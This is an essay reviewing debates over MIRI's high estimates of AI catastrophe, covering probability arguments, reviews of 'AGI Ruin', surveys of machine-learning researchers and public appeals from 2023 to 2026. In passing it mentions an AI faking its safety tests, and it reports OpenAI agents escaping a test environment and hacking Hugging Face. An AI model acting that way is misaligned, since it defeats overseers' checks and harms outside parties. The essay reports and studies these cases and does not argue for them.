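In 2026 one writer raised the same objection against a blogger who had reached an optimistic estimate in five stages. The writer pointed out that even 90% at every stage gives only a 59% chance of disaster, and 80% gives about a third. The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show that either figure is too low. Another commenter complained that people had started treating the name of the fallacy as a refutation, without asking whether the person they were criticising had failed to update from one step to the next.

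### Conditions for survival

The steps can just as easily produce a pessimistic answer. Soares gave the example of someone who thinks humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. He said these were not his own numbers. If survival needs five things to go right and each has a 50% chance, humanity has about a 3% chance of surviving.

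Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if some of these conditions failed. For example, a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, or a good one might succeed in less than 20 years. If humanity still had a 10% chance of surviving when at least one of the five conditions failed, its overall chance would be about 13%.

Links between the conditions can matter even more. For example, people might turn out to be generally competent in half of all possible futures, where each condition has a 90% chance, and incompetent in the other half, where each has a 10% chance. Each condition would still be 50% likely overall, but all five would hold together about 30% of the time, because a future that meets one condition would tend to meet the others too.

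Neither kind of calculation can settle how dangerous AI is, because the answer depends on how strongly the steps are linked and whether each is necessary, and multiplying their probabilities does not reveal either. Noticing that Carlsmith's steps push the answer down does not show that the true figure is 90%, nor does rejecting the 3% show that humanity is probably safe.

Soares accepted this when he made his own case in 2022. He listed many things that would have to go right and anticipated the charge that he was committing the fallacy in reverse. He wrote that the items were correlated because each depended on how competent humanity was, and he had seen little competence in the response to the coronavirus. He conceded that adding problems to the list could not lower the chance of survival below the chance that he was wrong about humanity's competence. He also allowed that his whole model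 might be badly off.

Given this concession, an estimate above 90% requires high confidence in Soares's picture. Suppose the risk is 99% if his picture is right and 20%, Christiano's figure, if it is wrong. Someone would then have to be about 89% sure that Soares is right to put the overall risk above 90%. A person who found MIRI's arguments better than Christiano's, and trusted them at 70%, would put it at about 75%. The near-certainty therefore depends on how much MIRI's leaders trust their own model over those of informed people who disagree. They may have good reasons for that trust, but they have had great trouble conveying them to people like Ngo.

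Part of the model supports high confidence. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* argues that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans, because any one of several advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would be enough. If there were three independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 87.5%. But this only makes it likely that AI will be powerful. The disagreement with Carlsmith was mostly about what such an AI would want and whether people could stop it.

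One reader of the exchange between Soares and Carlsmith found MIRI's account of misaligned goals sensible and would not have been amazed if it were true. He still could not imagine being 95% confident in it, because it relied on confused concepts and on guesses about systems nobody yet knew how to build. Another reader thought he was focusing on the wrong issue, and that the optimists' bigger mistakes were about specifying good goals in the first place and getting the world to cooperate.

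### Endpoints and paths

MIRI's defenders argue that it can be sure of the outcome without predicting much of what happens on the way. In the 2024 thread where readers argued about forecasting the climate of 2100, they gave several other examples. A radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute may decay at any moment, but it will almost certainly decay within an hour. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction more easily than the short-lived stages in between. And someone who cannot predict the moves of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, can still be sure that it will win.

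The reader who had complained about MIRI's lack of predictions accepted that endpoints are sometimes easier to predict. He said chemists know this from strong theory and long experience, but he had not seen a comparable reason to expect one particular ending after general AI arrives, let alone one in which everybody dies. The chess example has a similar weakness, because people are confident in Stockfish from knowing the rules, knowing what counts as winning and having watched it win many games.

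Another defender pointed out that Leonardo da Vinci guessed that people would one day fly, because birds do, even though his design was wrong. The complaining reader accepted that kind of forecast. He agreed that superintelligence was possible and could be dangerous, but objected to the much stronger claim that disaster this century was more than 80% likely unless the world paused.

A second critic based his objection on Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence. He argued that if events such as the success of language models made MIRI more confident, different events would have made it less confident. MIRI's theory must therefore have predicted something about those events, whether or not anyone wrote the prediction down. A commenter who worked on a "heavily empirical team at a heavily empirical lab" defended MIRI, saying that mathematicians learn things by thinking, without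 observing anything new. The critic agreed, and said he had meant only updates based on observation.

Someone in the thread then tried to supply predictions. His own models implied that the field would still have no clear theory of alignment, and that researchers would keep agreeing with each other without reasoning solid enough to justify it. These are real predictions, but many people who expect AI to turn out well would also make the first one.

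Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, asked the first critic whether the same criticism applied to him. Kokotajlo considered his views similar to MIRI's but less extreme, and thought extinction very plausible but not the most likely outcome. The critic said it did not apply, because Kokotajlo had repeatedly made detailed predictions about the next several years. The two disagreed about a great deal, so the critic was evidently not just calling pessimistic views "unfalsifiable". After they talked in person, Kokotajlo added that if two theories predict the same things until the end, neither is more testable than the other. An optimist who expects steady progress followed by a good outcome has the same problem as MIRI. This is a fair point against optimists who are as certain as MIRI, but it doesn't justify 90% confidence in either outcome.

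### "AGI Ruin" after four years

In spring 2026 a LessWrong user who was not an alignment researcher graded the 43 points in "AGI Ruin" against what had happened since. He still agreed with most of them. He had expected to be as critical of the list's reviewers as of the list, but afterwards he thought that progress had been "kinder to Paul's predictions than to Eliezer's".

The reviewer's main complaint was about words like "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution", meaning very unlike anything in the AI's training. Nearly everybody accepts that a powerful enough AI would be dangerous if misaligned. People disagree about how powerful it would have to be, and whether researchers can get useful safety work out of AI before then. The reviewer did not think the list answered either question. He would not have minded the vague wording if Yudkowsky had only been claiming that AI might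 be risky, but Yudkowsky was dismissing every technical approach.

The reviewer praised Christiano for predicting that companies would train AI on many short tasks, and that AI would speed up fields like software engineering while working closely with people. Yudkowsky often says that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its trajectory. The reviewer replied that some of the people who argued with Yudkowsky had predicted the trajectory rather well, so perhaps they understood something about rockets that he did not.

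The reviewer also criticized Yudkowsky's claim that an AI which learns to solve the problems we want solved will readily learn to solve others. By 2026 companies were spending billions of dollars on training environments for particular skills, and the reviewer thought those skills improved much faster than the rest. A critic replied that training can push one skill only a little ahead of the others. He added that the labs had made AI good at software, which speeds up AI development, but not at the conceptual work that alignment needs. Another commenter leaned towards the reviewer's view, struck by how little this kind of training seemed to improve other skills. All three wanted figures from inside the labs.

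The reviewer also rejected Yudkowsky's claim that people cannot check the plans of an AI that is better than they are. He wrote that current models were much better than he was at computer security, yet he could have understood almost anything they did if they had explained it. But those models were not trying to fool him. A commenter answered that Yudkowsky had meant the plan for a pivotal act, which might take people months or years to understand. Readers also told the reviewer that he had misunderstood the argument about whether training can make an AI care about the outside world and not just its own inputs. He agreed that he had attacked a straw man and said he would remove the section.

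His strongest evidence for gradual progress was that the sudden jump in capability described in the list had not happened when he wrote. Another commenter thought this was weak evidence of safety, because danger need not grow at the same rate as capability. An AI could improve by the same amount every month and seem harmless until it became able to fake its safety tests. The last harmless model and the first lethal one might be only one ordinary upgrade apart. If so, success with today's models is little evidence that later ones will be safe, but the same argument makes it hard to see what evidence could reassure MIRI.

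People also disagreed about whose predictions had been more accurate. One commenter thought Christiano was slightly ahead of Yudkowsky, but believed Christiano had lost a bet with him about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad. He also reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to the slow economic take-off he had once expected. Another commenter, who had spent a lot of time on MIRI's writing, recalled that around 2018 he found it completely implausible that an AI would improve itself to superintelligence within days or months before anything comparable existed. He said he would have predicted badly if he had deferred to MIRI's views as he understood them. MIRI's defenders now say that such rapid self-improvement was only a possibility MIRI wanted people to prepare for. A third person cited an old paper of Yudkowsky's that did not commit to a speed but focused on the fastest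 cases. The dispute is hard to resolve because Yudkowsky's written predictions seldom included numbers and dates.

He did so at least once in the year of "AGI Ruin", when he opened a prediction market in September 2022 on interpretability, the work he had said would come too late. Traders bet on whether, by the end of 2026, researchers will understand any useful pattern inside a large language model that would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science researchers in 2006. According to a commenter on the review, Yudkowsky bet the probability down to 25%. Even this forecast is ambiguous, since the answer could be no either because researchers failed to understand the models or because the patterns they found were all familiar.

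## What machine-learning researchers said in surveys and interviews

Nearly everyone who complained about MIRI's manner in 2021 and 2022 had sought out its writing or talked to its leaders, but most machine-learning researchers had done neither. From 2022 on, several people surveyed or interviewed such researchers, and the results give some idea of what puts them off.

### Eight texts and 28 readers

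In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns described a small pilot study of people picked at random from the 2021 authors at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. Participants were given eight short introductions to AI safety. About 28 people read all eight and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The table ranks the texts, with ties where Gates and Burns grouped several together.

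| Text | Liking | Agreement | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt, *More Is Different for AI* | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| Vael Gates, talk on what AI researchers think | 2nd | joint 2nd | 2nd |
| Sam Bowman, essay asking language researchers to engage with safety | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | 3rd |
| John Schulman, *Frequent arguments about alignment* | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
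| Stuart Russell, *Of Myths and Moonshine* | joint 3rd | joint 2nd | joint 4th |
| Paul Christiano, talk on alignment research | joint 6th | not given | joint 4th |
| Ajeya Cotra, *Why alignment could be hard with modern deep learning* | joint 6th | joint 6th | joint 4th |
| Joe Carlsmith, talk on his report | 8th | joint 6th | 8th |

With so few readers, small gaps mean little. A commenter gave the mean liking scores for the top two texts as 5.7 for Steinhardt and 5.4 for Gates, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.2² + 0.2²), or about 0.28, and chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.3 about 29% of the time. By this method, two texts would have to differ by almost 0.6 points before anyone could be fairly confident that researchers really preferred one of them. (The method is crude, because it ignores the fact that the same people rated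 both.)

In their written comments, respondents repeatedly said that they wanted to hear from AI researchers, that they disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk or fear, and that they wanted realism and empirical evidence instead of speculation.

MIRI wrote none of the eight texts, so the respondents were not judging its manner. Their complaints would apply more strongly to "AGI Ruin" than to anything they read. But they liked Carlsmith's text least, even though he was neither rude nor certain and his estimate of the risk was far below MIRI's. Researchers who found his talk too philosophical and speculative would probably also object to a courteous version of MIRI's argument.

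The ranking might reflect how much readers had to accept to agree with each text. Steinhardt's posts make no explicit claim about existential risk and barely mention alignment. One LessWrong commenter concluded that researchers seemed to like arguments for AI safety that left out the safety concerns. Another guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt and carry on with their career unaffected. Gates agreed that the texts differed in content as well as presentation. The study can't show which text persuaded people, because Gates and Burns asked readers whether they agreed with each one, not whether it had changed their minds.

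Gates's own talk is a partial exception, since it came second although it was entirely about alignment and existential risk. It reported on interviews with other AI researchers, so it could address the objections the audience was likely to have.

The writers' standing may also have affected the scores, since Gates and Burns had left the real names on. A commenter suggested repeating the study with the names swapped, so that Cotra's essay appeared under a famous machine-learning researcher's name. The commenter suspected that people find a claim deep when it comes from someone they respect but speculative when it comes from a stranger. Gates thought that standing clearly mattered but doubted that such a test could get the money or access to researchers it needed. Steinhardt, Bowman, Schulman and Russell were all established AI researchers, while Cotra and Carlsmith worked for a grantmaker.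 But Gates, who was not an AI researcher, scored well, and Christiano, who had co-invented RLHF, scored badly.

Everyone also received the texts in the same order, with Carlsmith's talk straight after Steinhardt's posts, which may have made the talk seem worse than it would have on its own. The participants were conference authors. Alignment researchers at a lab would have known most of the arguments already and might have ranked the texts quite differently.

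One reader objected that the study assumed the arguments were right and only needed better framing. The reader thought it would be more useful to find out why knowledgeable researchers disagreed. Gates had been doing this in interviews with 97 AI researchers. Five or six months later, 51% of them said the conversation had had a lasting effect on their beliefs. That is encouraging for patient discussion, but the effect was self-reported and nobody had tried a blunter interview for comparison.

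Gates and Burns recommended more short technical primers, more papers that people could forward to researchers, and more lists of problems that a machine-learning researcher could start on immediately. MIRI's critics say it fails to provide such lists.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Marius Hobbhahn (2022), then a doctoral student in Tübingen, gave his impressions of talking about the subject with between 100 and 200 academics, most of them also doctoral students. Some conversations were long, and others were brief chats in front of a poster. He reported that most people were more open to AI safety than he had expected, but that they really disliked alarmism. They took him less seriously when he began with the risk of extinction, and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how to control a system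 or find out what is happening inside it.

A commenter pointed out that Hobbhahn's poster talked about "catastrophic outcomes" from AI more powerful than people, and asked whether that wasn't alarmist. Hobbhahn replied that many of his conversations did get to extinction, but usually after about half an hour on other things. He also thought that telling people there are plausible arguments for extinction, but that even experts are very uncertain, was clearly more persuasive than saying "We're all gonna die".

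MIRI's critics have this comparison in mind, but the two statements differ in more than tone, since the first expresses great uncertainty and the second expresses none. Somebody who sincerely puts the risk above 90% would misrepresent their own view by using the milder wording, although they could adopt Hobbhahn's order and save extinction for later. Another commenter worried that leaving out extinction, even at first, would prolong the confusion of the many academics who already thought AI safety was about fairness or self-driving cars.

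Hobbhahn had more success with Cotra's arguments than the pilot study would suggest. He found that explaining in detail how deep learning could go wrong, as she and Ngo had done, usually worked well. The arguments may work better in conversation, where listeners can raise objections immediately, than in an essay. Hobbhahn advised people to explain the problem without pushing listeners to accept it, and to take criticism seriously even when the answer seems obvious, because the listener may be thinking about the subject for the first time. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, a review of several earlier surveys, gives much the same advice.

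He also found that academics tended to take papers seriously, even ones that had not been peer reviewed, but not blog posts. Most of MIRI's best-known writing since 2021 has appeared as blog posts and chat logs, so academics with this habit would have ignored it because of its format before its tone could offend them.

But Hobbhahn's gentler approach rarely changed what people did. Even those who agreed that the problem was very serious and knew they could contribute usually continued their existing research. Many wanted to describe their current topic so that it sounded more like AI safety. He thought this was understandable for doctoral students, who need publications and citations and might not get them if they switched fields. The few professors he talked to were the quickest to dismiss the subject. He suggested this was because they had built their status on their present work, had little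 reason to defer to a student, and had seen many excited predictions about AI fail.

Hobbhahn's recollections are weak evidence about which message works, because he is one person, he chose what to say to whom, and both his pitch and AI improved over the years. In a later comment he wrote that he now talked more to lawmakers, journalists and civil society, and that people in general seemed much more receptive. He credited the simple idea that companies are building something smarter than us without knowing how to control it, which he said most people find frightening. MIRI says much the same thing. Hobbhahn still guessed that fewer than one person in ten did anything substantial about it.

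### What people in the field called its mistakes

Euan McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and published the results through FAR.AI, a research nonprofit. Among other things, he asked them whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The most common answers that McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, counted were these:

- Nine thought the community relied too much on theoretical arguments, and Yudkowsky's Sequences were one of the main examples.
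- Eight thought it was too insular.
- Six thought it communicated badly with the wider world. Four of them complained about voices that were too extreme or strange.

The complaint about extremeness covered Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong, protests by the campaign group PauseAI, and the company Conjecture's attacks on moderate policy proposals. So at most four of the 17 raised MIRI's certainty as part of this complaint, while more than twice as many objected to the kind of argument that MIRI is known for. More people may have held these views, because McLean did not discuss every topic with everyone, and a person who said nothing about tone may still have disliked it.

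Turner had blamed a bad conversation with Soares for ending his interest in MIRI's circle. But when asked about the whole community, he raised objections that did not depend on how Soares had treated him. He criticized long, abstract arguments without experience behind them, loose analogies, and people not looking for ways to test their theories. He also disliked the hero worship of a few leading thinkers.

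Two interviewees criticised MIRI's research for depending on idealised models of agents. Hubinger, who had worked at MIRI and was now at Anthropic, defended it, saying that theory had been the best option because there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on when MIRI did most of this work. He now thought the best research was all empirical. Cotra criticised MIRI's secrecy. She took a group's reluctance to publish as a sign that its results weren't very good, since the group would have had little outside criticism and would have been more tempted to share anything impressive.

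David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, disagreed with the four who complained about extreme messages. He thought people were too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention and express the worry clearly.

McLean approached several MIRI staff for these interviews, but none was available. He considered this a serious gap because so many interviewees criticised the institute. Everyone he interviewed already took the existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so when they said that extreme messages put people off, they were mostly guessing how others would react, as Shimi had been in 2021.

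Academics outside the community had further reasons for distrust. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Krueger recalls that until quite recently most academics considered alignment "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion", which they would feel even if the recruiter were polite. Krueger had also written that some established researchers read unsupported claims on LessWrong and concluded that its users were at the peak of "mount stupid", where people know very little and are most confident. That is closer to the charge against MIRI, but these researchers were annoyed by confidence in claims they thought were baseless, and might have accepted the same confidence from someone who had shown evidence.

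Transformer also quotes Saphra calling safety research a "super, super hot topic" among computer science students today. Applications to MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. AI became much more impressive in that time, while MIRI became no gentler. Hobbhahn had already noticed that AI's progress was making his conversations easier.

### Whether sceptics knew the arguments

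*Analysis of AI Safety surveys* reports that only 39% of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI alignment, an early sign that little of this debate had reached ordinary researchers. It also reports that in a large 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those who had thought more about human-level AI and its effects on society were more worried about it.

Severin Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, examined this more directly. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of NeurIPS papers, and about 10% replied. Of the 111 respondents, roughly two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They said how well they knew four ideas from the safety literature:

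| Idea | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or better |
|---|---|---|
| The alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight: supervising systems more capable than their supervisors | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence: most goals give an AI reasons to seek things like survival | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition: an AI should aim at what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

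The third idea is a central step in MIRI's argument, and Yudkowsky proposed the last in 2004. Most of these researchers had evidently not read much by MIRI, and had probably never encountered its argument, let alone rejected it.

Researchers who knew AI safety concepts tended to be more concerned about AI risk. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of those unfamiliar with it. Researchers who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers.

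Field suggested that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it. The survey can't establish this, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. It also included around ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to. They knew the ideas and were far more worried than the other respondents, so including them would produce some correlation between familiarity and worry even if reading had no effect on the rest. Some well-informed people, such as Shah, also remain unconvinced by MIRI.

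Many respondents disagreed about timing. Before reading anything, 42% agreed that AI better than the best human scientists is too far away to be worth worrying about, and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Hobbhahn had similarly noticed that academics took safety seriously if they expected AI to transform the world soon. Researchers who think this will take a century have a reason to ignore MIRI regardless of its manner, though some respondents have presumably revised their forecasts since.

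In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. AI researchers showed a similar attitude in a large 2023 survey. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%, and the mean was 16%. The typical researcher therefore acknowledges a risk that would be intolerable in most other industries, but is still very far from MIRI's view.

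### Experiments with messages

Field's survey also included an experiment in which respondents rated their agreement with nine statements about AI before and after reading one of four randomly assigned passages. Russell's passage summarised the worry about alignment and carried the authority of a leading textbook author. Bill Joy's was a well-known warning, mainly about other technologies. Leopold Aschenbrenner's was a vivid scenario set in the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that mentioned neither general AI nor extinction.

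People became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no statistically significant effect from any passage. Readers rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, and one respondent complained that a passage had no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". These responses may reflect a mild preference for a sober expert over a dramatic storyteller. They may also reflect Russell's different argument or his far greater standing than Aschenbrenner, and the 2022 pilot had the same problem. The experiment is the closest thing to a controlled test on machine-learning researchers, but only 87 people reached the final part of the survey, about 22 for each passage, so it would miss anything but a large effect.

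In March 2026, Soares presented MIRI's message to about 180 people at Harvard in a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a moderated conversation that included counterarguments, and then questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compared the answers of the 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their median estimate of existential risk from AI, assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range.

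The change depended on how much people already knew about the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who described themselves as experts on the subject, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Two people are too few to show that the talk backfired with experts. The experts had probably heard the arguments before, which would explain why most kept their estimate, whatever they thought of the speaker.

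The newcomers' response counts against the idea that a stark message automatically drives people away. But they had chosen to attend a talk about a book with that title, and half the audience already put the risk at around 50% or higher. No comparison group heard a milder talk, and Kestin and Soares, one of whom was the speaker, acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give the answer that seemed expected.

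Larger message tests have looked at the general public. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the strongest. They argue that a phrase like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" may get attention but then provoke people to dismiss it, because reminders of death make people defensive. They infer this from psychological research on mortality. Their experiment compared topics, such as jobs and extinction, but did not compare blunt and measured warnings of extinction.

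Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI risk. The most successful story began with present problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the OpenAI agents that had escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and only then to future catastrophe. Hobbhahn had also learned to leave catastrophe until later, though his audience was very different.

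No published experiment seems to have tested whether machine-learning researchers respond differently to blunt and measured versions of the same claim about AI risk under the same author's name. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run. The standard errors in the 2022 pilot imply that individual liking scores had a standard deviation of about 1.1. An experimenter would therefore need about 200 readers in each of two randomly assigned groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 points. If one in ten people replied, as in Field's survey, that would take around 4,000 invitations, and the big conferences have enough authors. The experimenter could check months later who had read further or changed projects, which would measure engagement better than liking does. The labs' alignment teams are probably too small for such a test, and their members would recognise MIRI's argument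 in either version.

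## Public appeals and lab staff, 2023 to 2026

Without such an experiment, the closest substitute is to compare differently worded public warnings that reached lab staff. In March 2023 Yudkowsky demanded a worldwide halt to advanced AI development in a TIME essay. Two months later the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of slowing AI down.

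### The TIME essay

On 29 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called on AI labs in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Yudkowsky (2023) responded in TIME the same day with *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*. He respected the signatories and thought a six-month pause was better than none, but he had not signed, because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little.

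He wanted an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wanted governments to shut down the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and limit the computing power anyone could use to train an AI, then lower the limit as training methods became more efficient. He thought it could easily take thirty years to make superhuman AI safe. He wrote that if development went ahead, everyone would die, including children who had done nothing wrong.

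A passage on enforcement got most of the attention. Yudkowsky wanted governments to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" if a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster. He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to reduce the risk from large training runs. Futurism's coverage focused on the strikes, and many people online accused him of calling for violence or even for a nuclear first strike. But he had proposed that states enforce a treaty, with military force as a last resort, and had not suggested that anyone use nuclear weapons.

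At least two people with ties to the labs responded fairly sympathetically. Ngo, then at OpenAI, was among those who pointed out that a state enforcing a treaty is very different from individuals attacking people. Roon, a pseudonymous writer who was on OpenAI's technical staff by 2026, said he appreciated the honesty and looked down on people who thought doom was extremely likely but did not say things like this outright. But both men already followed the argument closely, so their responses are weak evidence of how their colleagues reacted to the essay.

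Yudkowsky was writing mainly for people outside the labs. Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard of the danger, they tended to say that maybe nobody should build such an AI. He found this saner than anything he had heard in twenty years of trying to get the industry to take the problem seriously. The essay did reach people outside the industry, and a reporter asked about it at a White House press briefing. One blogger, who shared most of Yudkowsky's worries but not his confidence, would have made the same central demand but left out the two sentences that critics quoted most. The blogger admitted it was hard to know which parts of the essay's boldness had helped it spread so widely.

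A LessWrong reader who put the risk at about 1% thought the disagreement was really about that number. He said people who believed 1% would find Yudkowsky's proposals deranged, while people who believed 50% would support them. Another reader replied that 1% of eight billion people is 80 million. The first reader's point counts against blaming the essay's wording, because a lab researcher with a low estimate would have rejected the airstrikes however gently Yudkowsky had put them.

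### The pause letter and the Statement on AI Risk

The Future of Life Institute's letter was much milder than the essay, but the labs mostly rejected it too. More than 1,000 technologists and researchers, including Elon Musk, signed it, but Roose (2023) noted in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that few of them worked at the leading labs. According to Cheddar, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google rejected the call for a voluntary pause. Fortune (2023) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complaining that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause".

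On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), another nonprofit, released its 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Of the first 50 people listed on the statement's page, 20 are at companies that develop AI. They include the OpenAI co-founders Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, and DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg.

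Dan Hendrycks, who ran the centre, told Roose that he had kept the text short so that experts who disagreed about particular dangers or remedies could all sign it. He had first shown it to a few prominent people, including Hinton, and from there it reached the labs. He called it a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their worries only in private. He said that people, even within AI, wrongly believed there were only a handful of "doomers". If he is right, these leaders already believed the risk was real, and needed a sentence they could agree with and enough respected people to sign it with them.

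Comparing the pause letter with the statement is more useful than comparing either with Yudkowsky's essay, because the two came out two months apart and the best public models hardly changed in between. Executives who had not signed the pause letter signed the statement, even though it used the more frightening word, "extinction." But the statement included no specific request. The demand for a pause therefore seems to have deterred lab leaders more than alarming language did.

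The pause letter and the statement also differed in other ways. Some users of the forum Hacker News suspected that the pause letter came from companies that were losing the race and wanted to slow down the leaders. By the time of the statement, Hinton had left Google and Altman had told the US Senate that advanced AI needed government regulation. Signing the statement also required little of its signatories. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked whether it was a marketing ploy, since a company that compares its product with nuclear weapons also advertises the product's power.

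### "Pacing the Frontier"

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July 2026, wrote that the leading AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They saw "a real risk" that AI would then improve faster than people could understand or control it, and said competition made it hard for any company or country to slow down alone. They therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and did not mention extinction.

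Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all employees of companies building frontier models. A copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (2026) shows 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A few days later, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324, which now included Sutskever.

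Amodei signed, although he has criticised alarmist language about AI. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, also signed, as did several researchers who had engaged with MIRI's arguments for years, such as Shah, Krakovna, Carlsmith and Hubinger. Signing did not require them to accept MIRI's estimate of the danger.

Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the letter. Anthropic told CNN it was glad to see broad agreement on the need for such tools, "including the ability to slow" AI development (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). OpenAI said that AI might someday accelerate so much that the world would have to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

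Most employees did not sign. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reproduced a count based on LinkedIn's staff numbers that put the share of staff who signed at 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind. Those staff numbers include everyone from researchers to recruiters, and he thought far more than 4% of the best-known people had signed. Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories withheld their names, so some lab staff were evidently still nervous about supporting even this request in public.

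The signatories disagreed about the danger. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, wrote that good outcomes were the most likely. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that an attempt at pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one that governments improvised in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, an operations manager at Anthropic, described the industry's plan to build things smarter than people, without knowing how to control them, as "objectively, an insane and suicidal thing to do". Her statement resembles Yudkowsky's own writing, and she published it under her own name on a page that her employer endorsed.

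Soares went through the letter clause by clause, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes. He objected to the opening line, that AI could help create a dramatically better future but that this is "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it immediately. He wanted the signatories to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. But he was glad the letter existed and thanked its coordinators. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's wording on the merits but thought the word "stop" would have lost the letter many signatures.

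### The appeals side by side

| | TIME essay | Pause letter | Statement on AI Risk | Pacing the Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | March 2023 | March 2023 | May 2023 | July 2026 |
| Author or organiser | Yudkowsky | Future of Life Institute | Center for AI Safety | Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise |
| Demand | Indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with force if necessary | Six-month pause on systems stronger than GPT-4 | Make extinction risk a global priority | US support for tools to slow AI if needed |
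| Certainty | Everyone dies if development continues | "Profound risks" | A risk, with no probability | "A real risk" of losing control |
| Tone | Blunt and personal | Urgent | Brief and formal | Diplomatic, with hopes for AI's benefits |
| Support from labs | Nobody was asked to sign | Few signatures | Three chief executives and many senior staff | 1,134 employees on the first day |

Appeals with more lab support are milder in tone, but they also make milder demands and milder claims about risk, so the table cannot show which of these differences mattered. Signatures are also a poor measure of how lab staff received Yudkowsky's essay, since he wasn't collecting any.

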